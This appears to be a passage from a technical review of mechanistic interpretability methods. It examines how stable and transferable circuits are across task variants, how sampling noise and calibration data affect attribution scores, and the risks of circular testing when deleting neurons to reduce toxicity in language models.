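Researchers are more likely to accidentally mix variants of one task in a reference set than to mix tasks as different as addition and entity binding. Rai and colleagues therefore wrote 32 variants of four tasks and compared pairs that differed in one respect. For the Mary and John task, they changed the number of people, the order of the names or the voice of the verb, or replaced the names with labels such as "Person X". For entity binding, one group of eight variants used lists of eight items and differed only in which item the question was about.

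They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the other variant in the pair. For a circuit found on variant i and tested on variant j, they calculated

shortfall = faithfulness of j's own circuit on j − faithfulness of i's circuit on j.

They counted a failure only if the shortfall exceeded the variation they expected from the choice of test prompts, typically about 0.06. The table counts a pair once for each model they tested it on.

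| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John sentences | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Rai and colleagues regard the seven pairs in the last column as their strongest evidence that a single task can involve different mechanisms. Switching from names to letters was one of the changes that caused failure in both directions. Transfer in only one direction is harder to interpret. One mechanism may include the other. For example, to add three numbers, a model might need everything it uses to add two, plus something more. Or two distinct mechanisms may partly overlap.

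The totals mostly describe entity binding, which accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs. The threshold for failure allows for variation in the test prompts, but not in the sample used to find the circuit. A circuit found on a new sample from the same variant might also fail, so some of the smaller failures may not be due to the difference between variants.

The largest failures are hard to explain that way. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the circuit found on questions about the first item in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The Jaccard overlap between circuits was 0.60 to 0.76 for neighbouring positions and fell steadily with distance, to 0.41 for the first and last positions. The model's processing thus seems to change gradually along the list, so there may be no natural place to divide the prompts into separate sets.

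### Grouping examples by their attribution scores

Rai and colleagues propose dividing the reference set into groups before averaging. Their method uses attribution scores to propose the groups:

1. Run EAP-IG on each example and keep the scores separate.
2. Rank the edges by absolute score. Mark the smallest group of top edges that accounts for 99% of the total with a 1, and all other edges with a 0.
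3. Compress this long list of ones and zeros into 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which preserves the main ways in which the examples differ.
4. Sort the examples into K groups with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each example to the nearest group centre and then recalculates the centres until the groups stop changing.
5. Average the scores within each group and select a circuit for each one in the usual way.

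In the invented example, an insult has a 1 for P, R and S, and a threat has a 1 for Q, R and S, so the method can separate them. But the second step discards the signs. Without P and Q, insults and threats would have identical lists, and the method would group them together even though S would still cancel in their average. A researcher worried about cancellation would need to keep the signs when grouping.

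To test whether the groups were meaningful, Rai and colleagues compared them with an equal number of random groups. They first mixed whole tasks and let a statistical rule choose the number of groups. In GPT-2 small, this divided a mixture of Mary and John sentences and sequence completion into seven groups, each containing only one task. The circuits for these groups worked on their own task and almost never on the other. The random groups contained both tasks, and their circuits worked moderately well on both.

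Variants of a single task were harder to separate. In seven pairs, neither variant's circuit transferred to the other, and the method put the two variants largely in different groups every time. The resulting circuits covered different variants clearly in four of these pairs and weakly in a fifth. Random grouping separated the variants in two pairs. In the remaining pairs, where at least one circuit transferred, the method's groups were not consistently better than random ones.

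The statistical rule tended to create too many groups within a task, so Rai and colleagues set K, the number of groups, to the number of variants they had written. This wouldn't work for a set of toxic replies, because nobody knows in advance how many mechanisms a model uses for toxicity. A researcher could try several values of K, but dividing any set, even at random, can create some apparent structure. The groups are therefore best treated as guesses to test on held-out examples, as Rai and colleagues recommend.

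### Circuits that change with the template

Wu and colleagues compared circuits for individual sentences. They collected 1,000 sentences for one task, written in different templates, and found a separate circuit for each. They used the same target size for every circuit, chosen so that faithfulness differed from 1 by less than 0.2 on average.

For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Wu and colleagues also found that circuits depended on the template in Pythia-160M and in two other tasks, the Mary and John task and one that required the model to choose a number greater than an earlier one.

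They argue that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase the same task in countless ways. This does not quite follow from the result, because countless phrasings could still share a small number of circuits. In GPT-2 small, all the templates for subject-verb agreement fell into two groups. But a researcher would not know whether a new template belonged to one of those groups or needed a third.

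Wu and colleagues also give an example of an intervention that had the opposite of its intended effect. They found a circuit that encouraged plural verbs in one sentence, but when they patched it in another sentence, the model favoured singular verbs. One case does not show how often such reversals happen. The equivalent for toxicity would be a deletion that makes the model less abusive in one style of writing and more abusive in another.

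Training models with fewer connections leaves less room for separate circuits, but it may not avoid the problem. Wu and colleagues tested this on code-writing models that other researchers had trained with most weights set to zero. As the number of nonzero weights fell, circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did circuits for different tasks, to a comparable extent. The models may therefore have been reusing a limited supply of components without merging the mechanisms.

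*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) also finds a circuit for each prompt, but its method needs no corrupted prompts. The method starts from an attention head attending to a particular word and splits the information reaching the head into signals. Each signal comes from one earlier component and lies along one direction in the model's internal space. The method removes the most influential signals until the head largely stops attending to the word. The removed signals become edges of the circuit, and the method then repeats the process on the heads that produced them.

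The prompts were sentences like the Mary and John one, with 15 wordings and two orders of names. The person who receives the object comes either first or second in the opening clause. The circuits in GPT-2 small formed two clear clusters, one for each order, and the wording made no clear difference. The circuits in Pythia-160M formed a larger number of small clusters, which followed the wording. The same reference set can therefore mix mechanisms differently in different models, so inspecting the prompts is not enough to tell how many circuits a model will use.

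Franco and colleagues also found that very different signals determine where one of the name mover heads in GPT-2 small, head 9 in layer 9, attends in the two orders. The head appears in the circuits for both orders and copies the right name to the output in each. For "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the name mover responds to that mark. When the right name comes first, this mark would point to the wrong person, and the head relies instead on more general signals about sentence structure.

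A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals. Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive, and in GPT-2 small only 63% of the signals had a description that passed their statistical test. But they measured the difference between the signals directly from the directions, so it does not depend on the descriptions.

They repeated the experiment in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese with mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits clustered first by the order of the names and then by language. The model used many of the same components across the languages, but often with different signals. Deleting a whole attention head might therefore affect several languages at once, while removing one direction from its input might affect only some of them.

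### Different circuits, same result

The results so far suggest dividing a reference set wherever the circuits differ, but circuits can also differ when the mechanism is the same. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a copying task in which they varied only how common the words were. The model sees five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five words again, after which it should give the target word. The words are unrelated in meaning, so the rule is the same whether they are rare or common.

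They divided the words into four bands by their frequency in the models' training data, and added a control condition with words from all four bands. They then searched for circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They ran three searches for each condition in each model, drawing new words each time, which gave 75 circuits. Their search algorithm, ACDC, patches edges one at a time and discards an edge if patching it hardly changes the output.

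Most of the difference between circuits had nothing to do with word frequency, although the circuits looked specialised. In the largest model, circuits from different frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.37, but two circuits from the same band overlapped by only 0.39. Only 15% of the edges that ACDC selected in any condition for that model appeared in all five. Circuits for rare words were slightly larger than those for common words in every model except the smallest.

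Bayat Makou and colleagues tested what the remaining differences did by starting with the edges that appeared in all five conditions, adding the edges that appeared in only one band, and measuring how much accuracy improved. Specialised edges should help mainly on their own band. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others. The gain on other bands was 81% of the gain on their own band in the smallest model, and 92 to 97% in the rest.

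These edges helped because the starting point was incomplete. In the largest model, the edges common to all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. But the edges in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters. This is probably because the model has several routes for the same information, and small differences between the prompts affect which routes ACDC keeps. This redundancy also makes it harder to infer causes from attribution scores.

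Bayat Makou and colleagues then replaced a model's internal state at the last word of one prompt with the state from a second prompt in another band. At the layer where this worked best, each of the four larger models gave the second prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. They did so about as often when both prompts came from the same band, so the models seem to represent the answer in the same form for rare and common words.

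To check that these tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow one of two rules, depending on the first word of the prompt. One rule was to copy a word from the prompt, and the other was to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Ablation confirmed that six models used different groups of components for the two rules. In these models, circuits found for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and worked almost perfectly on each other's prompts. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, and their accuracy on the other rule was 0.58, which is not much better than guessing because the test offered a choice between the two rules' answers.

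The result held up fairly well on subject-verb agreement, where Bayat Makou and colleagues found another 75 circuits. Edges specific to one band again helped almost as much on other bands. Only one of the five models showed a statistically significant advantage on the band the circuit came from, and that advantage was 0.019 in accuracy. Circuits for rare words were not larger this time, so that part of the first result may apply only to the copying task.

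### Structure and function

These papers varied different things, so their results conflict less than their titles and conclusions suggest. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words and kept the order, length and rule of each prompt the same. The other researchers changed the order of the names, the number of people or the wording, any of which could lead the model to process a prompt differently. The two most similar tasks are copying and sequence completion, which both require the model to continue an earlier pattern. The results agree on those tasks, as all nine of Rai and colleagues' sequence completion pairs transferred in both directions.

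Wu et al. and Franco et al. compared the structure of circuits, meaning which edges or signals they contain. The other two groups also tested how circuits function, by running a circuit found using one set of prompts on a different set.

| Circuits compared | Edge overlap | Performance on the other set |
|---|---|---|
| Rai and colleagues, pairs that transfer both ways | 0.54 (median) | No clear shortfall |
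| Rai and colleagues, pairs that transfer neither way | 0.45 (median) | Clear shortfall |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues, rare and common words in the largest model | 0.37 (average) | Accuracy of 0.86, compared with 0.88 on their own set |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues, copying and memorised table | 0.21 (average) | Accuracy of 0.58, compared with almost 1 on their own set |
| Wu and colleagues, two template groups in GPT-2 small | Almost 0 | No general transfer test |

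Overlap does not reliably predict function here. Circuits with an overlap of 0.37 performed each other's functions, while circuits with an overlap of 0.45 did not. These figures come from different models, methods and circuit sizes, so a small difference between rows means little, but no single cut-off would separate the circuits that transfer from those that do not. The median overlap is also almost the same for pairs that transfer in both directions (0.54) and pairs that transfer in only one (0.55).

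The near-zero overlap that Wu and colleagues found is more extreme than anything in the Pythia experiments, so separate mechanisms are a plausible explanation. The reversed intervention is consistent with that explanation. A more direct test would be to measure how faithful each template group's circuits are on the other group.

In the copying task, circuits found on rare words in the largest model had 92% accuracy on common words, but circuits found on common words had only 72% accuracy on rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, which contained most of the edges in the common-word circuits. When transfer fails in one direction, the cause may therefore be only that one circuit is smaller. Size cannot explain the 86 one-way results of Rai and colleagues, because all their circuits for a given model contained the same share of that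 model's edges.

An incomplete circuit could also fail on new prompts even if the model uses the same mechanism on them. When Bayat Makou and colleagues ran EAP-IG on the copying task and kept as many edges as ACDC had kept, the circuits for the four larger models had accuracies of 0.02 to 0.15, compared with 0.88 to 0.96 for ACDC. Rai and colleagues, who relied mainly on EAP-IG, partly guarded against this problem by comparing each circuit with the other variant's own EAP-IG circuit, but the missing edges may matter more for some variants than for others.

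Successful transfer does not prove there is only one mechanism. The half-and-half circuit worked on both addition and entity binding because it contained edges for both. A circuit may also work on two kinds of prompt because they use the same heads with different signals, as Franco and colleagues found for the two orders of names. Bayat Makou and colleagues avoided the first problem by searching each band separately. They acknowledge that they did not look for differences inside components, but the results of swapping internal states make large differences unlikely.

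The evidence therefore suggests that models can use different mechanisms for examples people would describe as the same task, and that two circuits can look very different even when the mechanism is the same. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence of different mechanisms than any overlap figure, though they are a small share of the pairs tested.

### Pooling insults and threats

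None of the four papers studied harmful behaviour, so we can only infer what their results imply for toxicity. The difference between insults and threats seems more like the difference between two templates than the difference between rare and common words. An insult usually describes a person, while a threat usually describes something that will happen to them, and the two often differ in grammar as well as vocabulary. It would therefore be risky to assume that a model produces both in the same way.

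If the examples involve different mechanisms, pooling them could hide the components behind the rarer mechanism or cancel the scores of components with opposite effects. Splitting the set leaves fewer examples in each half, which makes the scores noisier. If there is only one mechanism, the researcher may then mistake two noisy versions of its circuit for two mechanisms.

Trying both approaches takes little extra compute, because a researcher can average the same scores over the insults, the threats and the whole set without running the attribution again. Testing the resulting circuits on held-out insults and held-out threats takes more. If the insult circuit and the threat circuit each work on both kinds, pooling is reasonable. If only the threat circuit works on both, it may also contain the components required for insults, and the researcher could start with that one. If neither works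 on the other kind, the researcher should select components from each list separately. In the invented example at the start of this section, taking the top component from each list selects P and Q for deletion and leaves S in place.

Researchers also need to report the results for each kind of toxic reply separately. Suppose a model produces 80 insults and 20 threats in response to 1,000 held-out prompts, and 8 insults and 24 threats after a deletion based on the pooled scores. Reporting only the total, which falls from 100 toxic replies to 32, would hide the increase in threats.

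## Sampling noise and overfitting to the reference set

The 93 toxic prompts and 128 web passages in the OPT experiment are small samples of the text that could have been used. A neuron can have a high contrastive score on them and score near zero on another 93 toxic prompts. It may have ranked high by chance, because 93 examples are too few to average out the differences between prompts. Or it may respond to a quirk of the collection the prompts came from, such as openings that break off mid-sentence. In that case it will keep scoring high on any number of new prompts from the same collection, but not on prompts from a source without that quirk. A researcher who tests the deletion on the same prompts used to select the neuron will notice neither problem.

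Larger reference sets reduce sampling noise, but correcting for the quirks of particular prompt sources requires a wider range of sources. The test of a circuit is independent of how its components were selected only if it uses held-out prompts.

### How large a gap chance can produce

Suppose a neuron's score varies between examples with a standard deviation of s in both sets. The standard error of the difference between the two averages, which is the typical size of the gap when there is no real difference, is

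standard error = s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

With 93 and 128 examples, the standard error of the gap is about 0.14s. That is small enough to detect a fairly modest effect in a single neuron chosen beforehand. But the layers in question contain about 37,000 neurons, and the experiment deleted the 100 at the extreme end of the ranking. Even if no neuron had anything to do with toxicity, the top 100 would all show gaps of roughly 0.38s or more, with an average of 0.42s, assuming independent, normally distributed errors. That average is about three standard errors, and researchers usually call a result significant at two.

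The repetition experiment had fewer examples and a harder selection task. It used 53 prompts to select about 7,000 weights from some 28 million, so under the same assumptions chance alone would produce gaps of 0.57s or more.

Adding web text to the control set is easy but helps little, because the toxic set is smaller. With unlimited web text and 93 toxic prompts, the cut-off for the top 100 neurons would fall only from 0.38s to 0.29s. With ten times as many examples in both sets, it would fall to 0.12s.

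In practice, some of the differences are probably real. Suppose the real gaps vary across neurons with a standard deviation of 0.10s, on top of the sampling error of 0.14s. The share of an observed gap that is real is then, on average,

0.10² / (0.10² + 0.136²) = 0.35.

The top 100 neurons would have an average gap of 0.52s on the reference prompts but only 0.18s on new ones. A neuron can reach the top 100 because its real gap is large, because sampling error inflated its measured gap, or both, and only the real gap carries over to new prompts. Here the real gap would be about 35% of the measured one. With ten times as many examples, it would be 84%.

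These figures are only a rough guide. Neurons that are active together have correlated errors, so the number that pass a given cut-off by chance can be far above or below 100 in any one sample. Neurons also differ in how much their scores vary. If one neuron's scores vary ten times as much as the others', a typical error in its gap is about 1.4 times the other neurons' standard deviation, which is enough to rank it above almost all of them. Ranking by the raw difference in averages therefore tends to select neurons with highly variable scores. Dividing each gap by its standard error prevents this, but can promote neurons whose gap is consistent but too small to matter.

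A researcher can measure the effect of chance without assuming a normal distribution by shuffling the labels. For the OPT experiment, this would mean pooling all 221 examples, dividing them at random into groups of 93 and 128, and ranking the neurons again. After many repetitions, the researcher knows how large the top 100 gaps are when the labels are random. Every repetition reuses the same attribution scores, so this takes almost no extra compute.

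### What happens when researchers resample

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much scores vary across prompts. They patched every edge in GPT-2 small separately on each prompt and found that an edge's effect often had a standard deviation of about half its mean. With EAP estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

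If the standard deviation of an edge's score equals its mean, averaging over 100 prompts leaves an error of 10%. Many edges near the cut-off have scores within 10% of each other, so even an error this small moves them in and out of the circuit.

To see how much this changes the circuits, Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They varied the data by bootstrapping, generating entirely new datasets, and paraphrasing the prompts. For bootstrapping, they made 100 new datasets by drawing examples at random from the original, allowing repeats. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

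| Change to the data | Overlap, all combinations | Overlap, five shared combinations | Circuit error, all | Circuit error, five shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapping | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| New datasets | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The columns for shared combinations are needed because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the prompts for subject-verb agreement, where the Llama circuits had high errors. For the five model-task combinations tested with all three changes, paraphrasing and new datasets gave nearly the same circuit error.

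The low overlap under bootstrapping is harder to explain. Méloux and colleagues take it as a sign that circuits are very sensitive to which examples the dataset contains. But new datasets also contain different examples, and bootstrapping is supposed to imitate the variation between new datasets of the same size. For Llama-3.2-1B on the Mary and John task, the circuit error was 0.66 with bootstrapping and 0.15 with new datasets. Repeated examples can hardly account for that difference. The two conditions probably differed in some other way, such as the number of prompts, so the figure of 0.56 may overstate the effect of resampling.

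Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. Only GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement met this standard, scoring 1.00, while the other seven combinations of model and task scored between 0.33 and 0.69. The standard is strict for small circuits. Two ten-edge circuits that share nine edges have an overlap of 9/11 = 0.82, but if they share only eight, the overlap drops to 0.67.

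Changing the method while keeping the data the same had even larger effects. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, one EAP-IG circuit for the greater-than task had 28 edges. When Méloux and colleagues changed the ablation from averages to corrupted prompts, and combined the examples' scores by median instead of sum, they got a circuit of 10 edges. The overlap was 0.086, so the circuits shared three edges. The low overlap is partly due to the difference in size, which capped it at 10/28 = 0.36. The circuit errors were 0.19 and 0.20, so neither circuit was clearly better on this test.

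On the Mary and John task, two variants of the method found circuits that shared only one edge, an overlap of 0.071. But those circuits disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts, so they were poor explanations regardless of their overlap.

When Méloux and colleagues varied many settings at once in GPT-2 small, they obtained 330 circuits for the greater-than task. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of these circuits, and 94 appeared in at least 30% of them. Different settings therefore mostly select different edges from the same small pool, rather than arbitrary edges from the whole model. This makes an edge that recurs across circuits more trustworthy than any single circuit that contains it.

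### Making the scores steadier

Some of the variation comes from the attribution method, so a better method might reduce it. Wu and colleagues tested this for conductance-based scoring. From about 10,000 prompts per task, they drew four samples of 1,000, found a circuit on each, and measured the overlap between all six pairs of circuits. They did this for four models and three tasks, using one template at a time so that differences between templates would not count as noise. Circuits found with conductance overlapped about as much as those found with EAP-IG, or more, and were comparably faithful.

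An example from their proof shows an error in EAP-IG. Two components contribute to the output as the prompt changes from corrupted to clean in three equal steps. Component 1's activation rises by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3, but the output responds only in the first and last steps.

| | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in activation at each step | 1/3, 1, 1/3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Gradient at each step | 1, 0, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
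| True effect | 0.67 | 1 |
| EAP-IG: total change × average gradient | 1.11 | 1 |
| Conductance: sum of change × gradient | 0.67 | 1 |

EAP-IG wrongly ranks component 1 first because it weights every gradient equally, even though most of the activation's movement occurs where the activation has no effect. Conductance ranks the components correctly.

However, the proof concerns accuracy, which does not guarantee stability. If EAP-IG had the same error on every prompt, its circuits would be wrong but would not change between samples. The better overlap suggests that the size of the error varies between prompts, which adds noise to the average.

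Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept the EAP-IG scores and changed how they selected edges. Across ten samples of the data, 9.1% of the edges in GPT-2 small had a positive score on some samples and a negative one on others for the Mary and John task. For multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5, the figure was 6.5%. They ran EAP-IG on ten bootstrap samples and kept an edge only if the following interval lay entirely above or entirely below a threshold:

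average score ± 1.96 × σ / √10,

where σ is the standard deviation of the edge's scores across the ten samples.

This interval is too narrow. Each bootstrap score is already an average over a whole dataset, so σ itself estimates the standard error, and dividing by √10 makes the interval about a third of the correct width. Suppose an edge has an average score of 0.5 and a σ of 0.4. The formula gives 0.5 ± 0.25, which excludes zero, while the correct interval of 0.5 ± 0.78 includes it. With more bootstrap samples, almost any edge would pass this test.

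Even so, the filter raised average faithfulness on the validation prompts in all six combinations of model and task, which is useful for finding the edges that help the model perform the task. But when Nikankin and colleagues measured the distance from a faithfulness of 1, the filter increased it in four of the six. For the Mary and John task in Qwen-2.5, the distance rose from 0.03 to 0.28. This may be because filtering by sign removes not only noise but also edges that change sign between prompts and still matter on all of them, as component S did for insults and threats.

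LRP and Wanda also differ in how many examples they need. When Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues deleted half the weights of the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, LRP was unstable on small reference sets and improved steadily on larger ones. The model's perplexity after pruning with LRP averaged 11.85 with 128 passages and fell to 11.35 with 8,192. With Wanda, it was 11.52 with 128 passages. They lacked the memory to run Wanda on more than 1,024 passages, so it is unclear which method would be better on very large sets.

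Wanda is steady because the size of the weight is the same in every sample, so only the size of the input has to be estimated. LRP scores also depend on what the model predicts, which changes from text to text. This experiment tested compression, so it doesn't show how many toxic prompts LRP needs. But 93 short prompts contain far less text than 128 passages of 2,048 tokens, and LRP, which worked best for toxicity, is more likely than Wanda to give noisy scores with so little text.

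### Quirks of a single source

When all the examples come from one source, a larger sample measures the source's quirks more precisely without removing them. Suppose each source shifts a neuron's average score by some amount of its own, typically 0.2s, and that the shifts are independent. The typical error in the average is then

error = √((0.2s)² / number of sources + s² / number of examples).

| Examples | Sources | Typical error |
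|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.20s |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.20s |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.10s |

Nine thousand more examples from the same source make no visible difference, while dividing the original thousand among four sources halves the error.

Most of the evidence on where to draw the reference set from comes from model compression, where researchers call it calibration data. The usual choice is 128 passages of 2,048 tokens from C4, according to *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* (2025). An early comparison, *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning* (2023), concluded that the choice of calibration data can substantially influence the compressed model. *Is C4 Dataset Optimal for Pruning?* (2024) tested pruned models on nine tasks and found that C4 was reliable but not the best option. *NIRVANA* (2025) found that using more calibration examples did not necessarily improve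 pruning.

Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026) report the clearest results, in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*. They deleted 60% of the weights in Llama-3.1-8B with SparseGPT, a method that also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. They compared 15 sources of calibration data and several mixtures, each with 128 passages of 2,048 tokens, and averaged over eight random seeds, so little of the difference between sources is due to chance. The table shows the percentage of the original model's score that remained. MetaMath is a collection of mathematics problems, and the mixture takes equal parts from general text, commonsense questions, code and mathematics.

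| Calibration data | General | Commonsense | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 61 | 84 | 0.4 | 14 |
| MetaMath | 46 | 82 | 20 | 52 |
| Equal mixture | 60 | 85 | 52 | 38 |

With C4 as the calibration set, the model lost almost all its ability to write code. A researcher who tested only commonsense questions would have missed this, because accuracy on them differed by at most 2.85 percentage points between four of the calibration sets. *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (2025) similarly found that the choice of calibration data greatly affected sentiment classification but had little effect on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

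The mixture did best overall, although the comparison favours it because its four parts correspond to the four abilities that Xu and colleagues tested. It also kept an advantage on benchmarks that shared no tasks with the calibration data. Its average over the four abilities was 18.8 points higher than C4's when they deleted 60% of the weights, but only 4.6 points higher when they deleted 30%.

Other properties of the texts matter besides their subject. Xu and colleagues also had Llama write its own calibration texts. An earlier method, which also had the model write its own texts but without separate categories, preserved 46.7% of the model's abilities on average. Generating texts in the four categories raised the average to 49.2%. When they also selected texts with little repetition and a suitable perplexity for each category, it rose to 57.1%, close to the mixture's 58.8%.

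*Think Before You Prune* (2025) found something similar in models that write out their reasoning. Calibrating on worked mathematical solutions preserved more mathematical ability than calibrating on ordinary training text, but accuracy on difficult science questions was 2.2% lower. The models' own replies were the best calibration data when they included the reasoning, but were no better than the worked solutions without it.

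Compression deletes a large share of the lowest-scoring weights, while the toxicity experiment deleted the highest-scoring 0.3% of neurons, so these effects may differ in size for toxicity. The closest evidence on toxicity comes from Saadatinia and colleagues' experiment with different control sets, where changing the source altered the circuit far more than drawing a new sample did.

### Testing on the prompts used for selection

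Circular analysis, which neuroscientists also call double dipping, means using the same data to select something and to measure it. For example, researchers might scan people's brains while showing them faces and houses, pick the spots that respond most differently, and report the size of the difference at those spots from the same scan. The reported difference will be too large even if those spots really do respond differently, because the selection favours spots where noise happened to increase the difference.

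In the example with no real differences, the top 100 neurons have an average gap of 0.42s on the reference prompts and zero on any others. All 100 would pass a significance test on the reference prompts, because the test doesn't correct for the researcher having used the same data to choose the neurons.

Deleting the neurons and measuring toxicity on the prompts used to score them is circular in a less obvious way. LRP scores divide up the model's output on those prompts, so deleting high-scoring neurons is likely to lower the logits of the words the model predicted there and change its replies, even if the neurons have no general connection to toxicity.

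Circularity can also enter through smaller decisions, such as how many neurons to delete, from which layer and with which method. For example, Nikankin and colleagues chose to combine their filter with an algorithm that searches for the best-scoring connected set of edges, because this combination did well on the validation prompts. There it raised average faithfulness by 0.15 compared with the standard method, averaged over the six combinations of model and task. On the test prompts, the gain was 0.02 on average, and it was smaller than the validation gain in all six cases and negative in two. The validation and test prompts may differ in other ways, but we would expect a drop like this after choosing the best of several options.

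Even with only 93 toxic prompts, we can hold some out for testing without adding much noise to the selection. If we hold out 19 and select on the remaining 74, the standard error rises from 0.136s to 0.146s. To test on all the prompts, we can divide them into five groups and repeat the experiment five times, holding out a different group each time. Each repetition may select different neurons, so this measures how well the procedure works, not any particular list of neurons.

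Held-out prompts can be less independent than they seem. Some may be near-duplicates, such as prompts that consist of one word repeated three times, and these have to stay in the same group. The researcher may also have chosen the held-out prompts for their highly toxic replies, in which case the comparison with random neurons is still necessary.

### A ladder of tests

Held-out prompts can resemble the reference set closely or hardly at all, so one test cannot show how far a result generalizes. The table lists four tests, from easiest to hardest.

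| Test | Example for the OPT experiment | What a pass makes unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| New samples | Other prompts from RealToxicityPrompts | The neurons ranked high by chance |
| New templates | The same openings rewritten as questions or dialogue | The result depends on the wording |
| New sources | Forum posts and chat messages, with people rating the replies | The result depends on one collection or one rating service |
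| Ordinary use | Unselected prompts from the model's users | The result holds only where researchers have gathered toxic examples |

If a result fails on new samples, there is little point in trying the harder tests. Some shrinkage is normal, so an effect that is smaller than on the reference prompts is not a failure.

Circuits need testing across templates in both directions. In the case where Wu and colleagues found that a circuit had the opposite of its intended effect, the output measure was 0.12 in the full model and −0.22 with the circuit from the other sentence. The reverse transfer worked fairly well, giving 0.26 compared with 0.35 in the full model, so a researcher who had tried only that direction would have concluded that the circuits were interchangeable.

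Testing on a new source can reveal problems that new samples from the same source cannot. For example, the biomedical classifier of Cavus and colleagues did much worse on trivia. A result that holds on new samples but fails on a new source is still a finding, but only about the original collection of prompts.

Testing on ordinary prompts is the most relevant test, but it needs the most prompts because toxic replies to them are rare. Suppose a model gives a toxic reply to one ordinary prompt in 1,000. A test with 1,000 prompts would produce about one toxic reply before the deletion and perhaps none after it, a difference that could easily be chance. If n prompts produce no toxic replies, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, or 0.3% here. It would take tens of thousands of prompts to detect with reasonable confidence that the deletion had halved the rate. The same prompts can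 also be used to check whether the model has become worse at everything else.

Measuring stability does not replace these tests. Ranking weights by size alone needs no reference set, so it gives the same result every time and would have an overlap of 1. Yet when Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues compressed TinyLlama this way, its perplexity rose from 7.98 to 24.42, about twice as high as with Wanda or LRP. Circuits with low overlap may still work, as the copying circuits of Bayat Makou and colleagues did.

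Resampling also cannot detect a quirk that runs through the whole reference set. If all the toxic prompts break off mid-sentence and the control passages do not, a neuron that responds to unfinished sentences will rank high in every bootstrap sample and on every held-out prompt from the same set. Its score will drop only when the researcher tries toxic prompts that are complete sentences.

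## Does a high contrastive score show that a component causes the behaviour?

Suppose a neuron in OPT scores much higher on toxic prompts than on web text, and does so again on held-out prompts from several sources. It is tempting to conclude that the neuron makes the model toxic and that deleting it would help. This conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The neuron's score estimates what would happen if researchers removed it.
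2. Its average over the behaviour set describes the behaviour in general.
3. Subtracting the control score removes everything the two sets share.
4. Removing the highest-scoring components therefore removes the behaviour and little else.

### Backups

A model may have a backup that takes over when a component fails. Suppose a primary component adds 3 to the output measure. Its backup adds nothing while the primary adds at least 2.5, but makes up the difference if the primary adds less.

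| Removed | Output measure | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | – |
| Primary | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Backup | 3 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 3 |

Ablating one component at a time gives the primary a score of only 0.5, although in the intact model the primary is active and the backup contributes nothing. The gradient on the intact model gives the primary 3, because a small change in it does not activate the backup. LRP also gives it 3, its full share of the output. These two scores correctly describe the primary's contribution but greatly overestimate the effect of deleting it. The backup scores zero with all three methods, so a researcher who deletes the top-scoring components will leave it in place.

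*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a standard puzzle about causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy had not thrown, so her throw seems to make no difference unless we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits. In a model, researchers can do this by pinning later components to their clean-prompt values while patching an earlier one. In the example above, pinning the backup at zero raises the primary's effect from 0.5 to 3.

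The ranking can reverse in a real model. GPT-2 small has backup name movers that help name the right person when researchers ablate the main name movers. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched each group without pinning anything, the backups scored 0.74 and the main name movers 0.14. When they averaged over many choices of components to pin, the main name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

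Pinning shows what a component does in the intact model, but nothing is pinned when components are actually deleted. Removing a behaviour therefore requires knowing which components to delete together. For this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues also developed JuntaLearner, which scores sets of attention heads. It samples many sets, patches all the heads in each set together, and favours heads from sets with large effects when sampling later sets. The sets start large, to catch heads that matter only in combination, and then shrink to separate the important heads from the rest.

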